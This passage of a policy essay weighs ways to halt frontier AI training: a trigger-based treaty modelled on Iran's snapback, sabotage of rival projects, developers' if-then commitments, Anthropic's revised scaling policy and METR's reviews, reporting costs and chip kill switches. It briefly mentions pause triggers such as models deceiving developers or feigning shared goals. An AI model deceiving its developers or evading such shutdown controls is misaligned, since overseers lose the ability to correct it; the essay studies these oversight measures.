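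The drafters do give conditions for lifting the restrictions. These include years of success in alignment research (work on giving AI systems acceptable goals), wide agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The drafters doubt that early advanced systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough to solve alignment. They also argue that preparing for a halt of decades would leave leaders free to end it sooner. But they don't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. Since the Council needs consensus to relax the limits permanently, either power could keep the halt going after the other thought it was safe to end it, so the critics are at least partly right.

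Another critic calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest known training run, and suggested allowing 64. The drafters answered that they were trying to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which are far smaller. They conceded that they don't yet have good answers about exactly what research to restrict.

The most basic criticism is that no superpower would sign away so much control. The drafters admit that they have little expertise in withdrawal terms, but they assume that leaders would sign only if they were already very worried about superintelligence. Such leaders would compare joining, which lets them keep running existing models, with staying out, which means being cut off from chips and perhaps attacked. That answer is reasonable, but it means the draft is a plan for governments that are already convinced of the danger.

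### How long treaties take

If leaders did change their minds, their negotiators would probably still need longer than the six months that an American halt might buy.

| Agreement | Negotiation | From signing or final agreement to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years (1980 to 1992) | 4 years 3 months |
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear weapons) | 9 years, with breaks | Over 3 years |
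| Iran nuclear deal | 20 months after an interim deal | 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months of formal talks | 15 months |

The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow to take effect partly because 65 countries had to ratify it first. An agreement between two countries could avoid that delay. The Montreal Protocol was quick partly because governments had already signed a framework convention in 1985, which left the limits for later.

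Even the Montreal Protocol's timetable would be awkward for a compute threshold. The protocol took effect 25 months after the first formal session. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, it would fall almost ninefold in that time, so a limit chosen on the first day would be badly out of date. Negotiators should therefore decide early how the limit can be changed, and set the limit itself last.

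A president can save time by avoiding the US Senate, which has to approve formal treaties by a two-thirds vote. The Iran deal took effect quickly because it was a political commitment that didn't go through ratification. That also made it easy for President Trump to abandon it in 2018.

### A treaty that waits for a trigger

A treaty with MIRI's limits would start a halt as soon as it came into force, so governments couldn't use it only to prepare for one. They could instead agree on the limits now and have them take effect only when a specified event occurs. Such an agreement would be the closest international equivalent of an off switch.

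The 2015 Iran deal contained something similar, known as snapback. Iran accepted intrusive inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment, and the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Any country still taking part in the deal could report that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would only have helped bring the old ones back.

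The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany tried to use it on 28 August 2025. They had offered a six-month delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

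The snapback mechanism had therefore worked as designed, ten years after it was agreed. But Iran, Russia and China called the result invalid, and by November Iran had declared its September arrangement on inspections void. Snapback restored the legal duty to impose sanctions but couldn't make Russia and China comply, and inspectors lost access just when other governments most wanted information.

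An AI agreement could reverse the default in the same way, so that if any member raised the alarm, the limits would begin unless all the others voted to stop them. The 30-day wait would have to be much shorter, because a developer with a million H100-equivalents can finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. Members could switch off their largest clusters within a day or two and debate the alarm afterwards.

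If one member could trigger a halt, a country that was falling behind would be tempted to use it against the leader. Unlike the countries that used snapback, it would have to stop its own developers too, but it would usually have less to lose than the leader. A halt triggered by one member could therefore expire after, say, 60 days unless the others agreed to extend it. The members could also base the trigger on a condition that is harder to manipulate, such as a model's results in tests that both sides have accepted.

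Declarations and inspections would still have to start when the treaty was signed. Snapback worked as law because the sanctions were already written and governments had enforced them before. If monitoring also started only at the trigger, members would be arguing about cameras and lists of sites during the emergency. So this option supports premise 2 of the objection more than MIRI's draft does, though companies could keep training until the trigger.

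### Chips and sabotage instead of a treaty

Governments could also try to restrain each other without an agreement. The United States already does this by restricting chip supply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Offering China more chips might therefore persuade it less than MIRI hopes. Further restrictions would slow the growth of China's computing power, but they wouldn't turn off the chips it already has.

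In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a harsher form of pressure. They argue that if a state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage its project. A rival could begin by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. If each side expected this, neither would try to dominate. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

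Sabotaging a rival's AI project needs the least new preparation, because large states already have spies and cyber units. But a state has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous, and there may be no visible sign of that. Two governments with different estimates could each think the other's project had become dangerous. A country whose project was damaged could also move it to smaller, better hidden sites, or retaliate against the attacker's data centres.

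Iran's nuclear programme gives some idea of what sabotage can achieve. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had about 19,000 by 2013. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was. In both cases, nuclear-armed states attacked a country without nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons.

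| | Full treaty in force | Treaty with a trigger | No treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states agree on first | Limits, inspections and penalties | The same, plus the trigger | Nothing |
| What happens before a halt | Negotiation only, since the halt starts with the treaty | Declarations and inspections | Spying and export controls |
| How a halt starts | When the treaty takes effect | Automatically, unless members vote against it | A state backs down or suffers an attack |
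| Most likely failure | Nobody signs | A major power rejects the trigger | A misjudgement starts a wider conflict |

The three can also work together, as they do in MIRI's draft, where the threat of attack supports the treaty. Sabotage may be useful against a small group that ignores everyone else, but it is a poor way to keep a halt between the United States and China going for years.

### What American and Chinese officials have said

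Official talks are still far from any of this. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed to start new discussions on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

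Beijing called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also reports that Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release.

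Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this a major achievement, but in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements so far also leave out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

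None of these announcements limits training, but they resemble the early steps in an appendix to MIRI's draft, which sets out stages by which governments could move towards the full agreement. In the first stage, leaders make joint declarations about how they will and won't use AI, and their governments begin tracking chips. In the second, officials set up secure channels, confidentially tell each other the locations and capacities of their data centres, and give notice of very large training runs. They negotiate limits only in the third. Washington and Beijing have begun on the declarations and the channels, which require little of them. Exchanging lists of data centres would be a better test of whether they are serious, and neither would have to slow down to do it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

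### One country stopping first

Critics of the off switch say that one country's ability to stop is not credible on its own, because its rivals would carry on. One precedent gives this argument some support. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviets resumed after about 18 months.

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspectors, and none of them tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. This counts somewhat against premise 1 of the objection, that a credible stop needs monitoring and enforcement. But each side could detect most large explosions from a distance, whereas a training run in an existing data centre is much harder to recognise.

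An American halt could be more persuasive if it were conditional. The United States could stop its large training runs for 90 days, invite Chinese inspectors to confirm this, and promise to extend the halt only if China shut down its largest clusters and let Americans check them. This would be risky, because Chinese companies have over a million H100-equivalents, and a million of them working on one run could match Grok 4's training compute in about 15 days. But if China refused, the United States could resume training, having lost about half of its estimated six-month lead.

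The two governments wouldn't need a finished treaty by the end of the 90 days. In the interim deal of November 2013, Iran froze the most worrying parts of its nuclear programme in return for limited sanctions relief, while talks on the full agreement went on for another 20 months. An AI equivalent might keep the largest clusters in both countries switched off while negotiators worked on thresholds, research and other terms. It would need only a list of sites and some inspectors, but while it lasted, both countries would lose whatever those clusters had been doing for ordinary users.

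One country's off switch is credible for a short halt and as an opening offer in negotiations, but not for a halt lasting years. It may also be necessary for any agreement. China would have little reason to accept limits in return for an American promise to stop if the US government had no legal power to stop American companies.

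## Relying on developers' own promises to stop

A developer can stop its own training run without a new law, an inspector or a treaty. If the leading companies could be trusted to do so when their models became dangerous, governments would need to set up much less. Premise 1 of the objection, that a credible stop needs monitoring and enforcement, would then be wrong. Several companies have made such promises since 2023. Anthropic made one of the clearest but withdrew the central part in February 2026.

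### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated step, such as stopping, if a stated danger sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, gave the standard account in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the danger sign is a model's ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company that found this ability would have to protect the model's weights from theft and prevent users from getting such help. If it couldn't do this in time, it would delay the model's release or further development.

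Karnofsky's case for such promises resembles the case for an off switch. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if it does, and they can prepare the tests and safeguards in the meantime. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed six capabilities that might warrant this kind of planning. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies, and sixteen companies had pledged, around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to write similar ones. They also pledged that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within their own limits.

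These promises depend on companies recognising the danger sign. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, imagines the triggers for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as a model deceiving its developers or pretending to share their goals. It argues that companies should pause because AI models have since done or nearly done everything on the list. That conclusion doesn't follow if the triggers were too cautious, since a model can deceive researchers in an experiment without being able to do much harm. But a company that writes its own triggers can always decide, as it approaches one, that the old wording was too cautious.

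### What three companies promise

A promise to hold back a finished model is much weaker than a promise to stop training one. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger signs | Faster AI research, biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, faster or automated AI research, models that might undermine human control |
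| Main response | Risk reports, a safety roadmap, some outside review | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Security measures, and a safety case before release |
| Who decides | Its own executives and board | Its leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's own governance bodies |
| Promise to stop training | Only under conditions that involve competitors | Yes, at "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards | No outright promise |
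| Effect of rivals' conduct | Affects whether it must delay | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Said in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework may depend on others |

OpenAI's promise to stop is the firmest of the three, but it applies only at a very high level of danger, which the company calls "Critical". For AI self-improvement, one test for this level is whether the company can make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic measured its own speed-up against a factor of two. Two companies whose research had sped up equally could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they had to act, even though each was following its own policy.

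### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally committed to a Responsible Scaling Policy that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The October 2024 version let Anthropic relax its requirements if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, so the promise already depended partly on rivals. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

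In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this arrangement. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor described the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses.

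The new policy still promised to delay development, but only if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is sensible for a company with a long lead, which can lose a few months and still be ahead. The promise does much less when the race is close. If three companies are within weeks of each other, each can truthfully say that it has no significant lead, so none has to delay.

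Anthropic has revised the policy several more times. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The July version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In it, Anthropic also recommends safety measures for the whole industry, separately from its own commitments. By August, Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automating AI research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

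Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. Giving them no weight goes too far, since Anthropic published the change to its policy and gave its reasons, and other parts of the policy still affect what it does. But Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and a competitor deciding whether to stop has little reason to rely on a promise that the company making it can rewrite.

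### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

The policy's next big test was its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or only expects it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work significantly, but put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

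In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

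This was METR's second critical review of the year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

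METR's own study went much further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks on it between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining performance data on released and unreleased models, along with records of computing, staffing and staff surveys. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

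A threshold of two is awkward to apply because the estimates are so uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

It also matters whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part that AI causes. If progress is s times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share f of the increase, AI alone makes it

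1 + f(s − 1)

times as fast. With s at 1.9 and f at 0.8, the result is 1.72, which is short of a doubling. With s at 2.8, the top of the confidence interval, it is 2.44. An honest company could therefore announce that it had crossed the line or that it hadn't, and a company under commercial pressure would know which answer it preferred.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a method for building dangerous models faster would help everyone else build them. But it means a company's strongest evidence of danger may also be what it most wants to keep secret.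 Rival governments face the same difficulty when they try to check each other's data centres.

Anthropic gave METR some protection by letting it say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier and much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions.

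On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy in force until February, crossing a threshold would have obliged the company to have the matching safeguards ready or pause. The policy in force in November did not automatically require either. It mainly required risk reports, outside review in some circumstances and continued work on the safety roadmap. Anthropic did not announce a pause.

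Anthropic deserves some credit for telling investors about the threshold when it could have argued that the evidence was unclear, but the warning came late. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its disagreement 113 days later. In that time, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could have completed nearly four training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so future warnings may be even less clear.

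### The September accord

A promise shared by the leading companies might escape some of these problems, since each would know that its rivals had made it too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

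- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These controls cover training, unlike the shutdown abilities listed in the AI Kill Switch Act. But none of the four layers sets a shared danger threshold or commits anyone to stop, and the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

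The accord has no legal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Even a group this senior can't fine a company for breaking the accord, because the accord creates no legal duties. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did the many smaller companies that might buy enough chips to catch up.

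### Why developers say they can't stop alone

Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause was mainly about competition. If a cautious company stops and its rivals don't, a less careful company builds the dangerous model only slightly later. The cautious company also loses revenue, staff and influence over regulation. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. People in the industry signed "Pacing the Frontier" to ask for the government's help, which suggests that they don't think their employers' promises are enough.

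The argument is convenient for companies that want to continue, so it deserves some suspicion. It is also weaker for a company in the lead than for one that is behind, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy. Companies do hold back individual products. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But OpenAI could do either without stopping its other training.

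Conditional promises could in principle solve the competitive problem. If each of three companies promises to stop when the other two do, all three can stop together without losing ground. But all three can also carry on without breaking their promises, because the others haven't stopped. Somebody has to set a date and confirm that all three have kept to it. Competitors who agreed to hold back their products might also break antitrust law unless the government had approved the arrangement. An authority that sets the date, checks compliance and protects the companies from prosecution is already a large part of a state-backed off switch.

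Voluntary promises are still useful to anyone building an off switch. Companies that prepare for their own thresholds develop tests and employ people who know which training runs matter and how to halt them safely. A government that ordered a halt would want to begin with those tests and people. METR's study was also a small trial of outside inspection, and it showed that visitors could learn a lot about a company's progress in eleven weeks. But from these sources a government would learn nothing about companies that never made a promise, and only what the others chose to show about their own compliance.

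### Writing the promises into law

Supporters of voluntary commitments reply that the commitments are only a first stage. Karnofsky presented the if-then form as a framework that others besides companies could use, and the September accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Congress could take a threshold that several companies already test for, require all of them to test for it the same way, and specify what happens when a model crosses it. That would be quicker than writing a policy during a crisis, and companies would find it harder to call their own threshold unworkable.

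Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. But each company mostly defines what counts as acceptable, so the code does more to make companies judge the risks than to settle what they should conclude. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them revise those frameworks. Such laws make breaking a promise riskier, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

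Developers' promises would therefore have to change substantially to provide a power to halt. Officials or independent evaluators would have to do the measuring, with access to the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. They would need a trigger that is easier to check than a doubling in the pace of research. The rule would also have to bind every developer at once, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its pause.

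The political obstacle is that companies accept promises partly because they are voluntary. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and cited the companies' willingness to police themselves as a reason for confidence. Some of the accord's critics wanted binding regulation and legal liability instead. Just after signing it, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

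## Bearing the cost of monitoring in normal times

If governments turned developers' promises into binding rules, companies would have to file annual reports, and officials would have to check them and keep them secret, even if no halt ever came. The paperwork would cost little if the rules covered only the biggest developers, but a lot if they covered everyone who owns a few servers. Official estimates also leave out some of the risks that worry opponents most, such as leaked secrets and new openings for hackers.

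### Two official estimates

In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS expected the quarterly reports it proposed that September to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. If the rule covered 15 companies, the most BIS expected, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost each company about $67,000 a year. A cluster of 100,000 H100s rents for about $200,000 an hour, so a year of reports would cost a company about as much as renting the cluster for 20 minutes.

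The estimate may be too low. BIS's follow-up questions would have covered the company's security, who held the model's weights, and red-teaming results. Any clarification would have been due within seven days. Even a company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. CCIA, a technology trade association, wanted one or two reports a year and 60 days for answers instead of 30. It also pointed out that BIS would have to review a lot of information quickly (CCIA 2024).

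Annual reports alone would work poorly for a halt, because a developer could start and finish a large run between two of them. A reasonable compromise might be an annual list of clusters and a brief notice before each large run.

The other American proposal would have cost much more. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) put the cost at $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, for 25 to 1,837 providers. The range is wide because Commerce didn't know how many firms resold cloud services, and the upper figure includes every American telecommunications reseller, though most probably don't sell cloud services. The average cost per provider is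 about $11,000 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

Commerce expected each identity check to take 20 minutes. It estimated that the industry would spend 245,229 hours learning about the rule and setting up its programmes, then 84,494 hours a year on updates and certifications. The annual figure is 17 times the total for the training-run reports. Commerce put the government's cost at $409,200, but the numbers in its calculation multiply to about $1 million.

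The EU's original assessment of the AI Act includes no comparable figure. The European Commission estimated the law's costs in 2021, before lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models.

### How many organisations a threshold covers

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Few organisations can spend that much on one model. BIS's count of 15 is two years old and covered only the United States, so 30 developers worldwide is a reasonable guess for late 2026.

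A threshold of 32 H100-equivalents would cover far more organisations. Two servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips each would exceed it, and a university department or a start-up might own that many. Nobody has published a count of such owners, but a range is easy to work out. If the world has S chips, a share q of them is in small clusters, and the average small owner has c chips, the number of owners is

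N = qS / c.

The table uses 50 million H100-equivalents for S, the projection from Epoch AI's growth rate. The shares and averages are assumptions.

| Share of chips held by small owners | Average of 50 chips | Average of 200 | Average of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 owners | 2,500 | 500 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

The lower threshold would cover 12,500 owners, about 400 times as many as the higher one. If each owner spent 333 hours a year on reports, the total would be 4.2 million hours, or about $830 million. A form that took one working day would reduce the total to 100,000 hours, or $20 million. If two inspectors visited each owner for a day every year, governments would need about 115 full-time inspectors.

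A low threshold is therefore practical only if most owners have very little to do. Governments could put more of the work on chipmakers and server makers, which already record their sales, and ask owners to report only resales and moves. Officials could then send long questionnaires only to the companies able to train frontier models.

### Identifying cloud customers

The 2024 cloud proposal was expensive partly because it covered much more than AI. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (Slack, Duffy and colleagues) lists proxy services, content delivery networks and the services that look up website addresses among those covered. The proposal would have applied checks like those banks use, even to free trials. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition lacked "a coherent and rational scope"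 and that the standards for compliance were too vague. Others had warned Commerce that capable attackers would know how to get past an identity check.

Commerce refused to exempt small providers because an attacker needs only one weak point to get into a network. That reasoning doesn't apply to a halt, because a developer needs thousands of chips. Officials could ignore nearly all cloud accounts and identify only the customers who rent large clusters. The company that owns the cluster would have to count the chips each customer rents, since a customer might split its order among several resellers.

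The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which has a threshold of roughly 750 H100s, is closer to this. Whether it applies depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so data-centre operators have to find out who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule still applies if the chips change hands or the data centre changes its customers. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires Chinese buyers of certain licensed chips to screen remote users.

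According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule is meant to prevent companies from evading export restrictions through data centres in other countries. Some operators are therefore already paying for customer checks that a halt could use. The extra cost of an off switch would come from extending those checks to American developers and to the cloud companies that serve only them.

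### What the records reveal

Customer records can reveal business plans. If a drug company rents 5,000 chips for three months, a competitor who learns of it might guess that a project has reached an expensive stage. The 2024 proposal would also have required the names and addresses of anyone who controlled a foreign customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Although the proposal targeted foreigners, it would have affected Americans too, because providers would have had to check customers who claimed to be American.

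Satellites can already locate the largest data centres. But a register would also show who uses each building and how many chips it contains, and it might reveal smaller sites that work for an army or an intelligence agency. If states were threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, they could use a stolen copy to choose targets.

Data on workloads is even more sensitive. A power meter can show when a developer begins and ends a large training run, though it can't reveal the model's weights. Rivals and investors would like to know when those runs happen.

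Military computing is the hardest case. Exempting military sites would protect their secrets but give a government an obvious place to hide a forbidden run. Exempting only small military clusters might be safer, because one with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, although a government could link several of them.

Confidentiality laws give limited protection. The Defense Production Act would have prohibited officials from publishing companies' answers to BIS unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence, but it could not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

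### Collecting less information

A government could ask each company only for its total number of chips and the share it uses for training. Officials could compare the totals with chipmakers' sales and notice a large gap without learning where the chips were. But without locations, they couldn't check a total by visiting data centres. If a company reported a million H100-equivalents and said 90 per cent of them did inference, the other 100,000 chips could perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and inspectors wouldn't know where to look for them.

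Companies could instead keep the details and give officials only hashes of them:

1. Every six months, a company writes a separate entry for each site, with its address, chips and main users.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry, so that nobody can work out the contents by hashing likely guesses.
3. It sends officials the hashes and keeps the entries.
4. Officials choose a few hashes at random, ask for those entries and inspect the sites.
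5. If the government orders a halt, the company hands over the rest.

This would postpone most of the disclosure until somebody used the switch. A company couldn't rewrite its list when a halt began, because the hashes would no longer match. But the method wouldn't expose a site the company had left out from the start, and officials couldn't plan a shutdown of buildings they didn't know about. They would need at least a contact for every site large enough to matter in the first days of a halt.

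An independent custodian could hold the full entries, which would solve the planning problem if the custodian were allowed to prepare shutdown orders. Companies and governments would then have to trust the custodian, and thieves would have another target. For checks on workloads, the private facility that releases only a pass or a fail keeps the most information secret, but officials may not learn why a check failed. An innocent error and an attempt to cheat could look the same until the company agreed to reveal more.

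### The dispute over kill switches in chips

In the summer of 2025, some members of Congress wanted advanced chips to report their locations, while Chinese regulators suspected that Nvidia's H20 already could. The regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" features. Nvidia replied in a post in English and Chinese, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) names the post's author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

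NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips have any of these features and argues that they never should, because a built-in control is a permanent single point of failure. An attacker who takes it over gains the same power as its rightful holder. Reber accepts software for monitoring or remote wiping only if customers choose to install it and control it themselves. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

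His main precedent was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The best known, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. A control inside a chip can fail against the people it was meant to stop, which should worry supporters of an off switch as well as its opponents.

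Supporters of hardware mechanisms reply that much of this doesn't apply to what they propose. FlexHEG's public design would leave no secret back door, and if several parties had to approve a shutdown, one stolen key would not be enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that cryptography already supports verification across the internet, and suggests that checks on AI hardware could protect every party's security in a similar way. A location check, such as the optional one Nvidia itself later built, also needn't let anyone disable a chip.

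The post also lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that contain Nvidia's processors. A law could exclude these products by covering only data-centre AI chips, but hospitals also use those chips, through cloud services.

Nvidia sells chips in both countries and has a commercial reason to reassure both, but its warning about remote shutdown is sound. It applies especially to Aguirre's proposal for chips that stop unless an authority keeps renewing their licences. An attacker could shut down such chips by blocking the renewals, without having to send a false shutdown order. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, a one-hour failure of the world's whole stock would waste about $100 million of computing, apart from any harm to people who relied on it.

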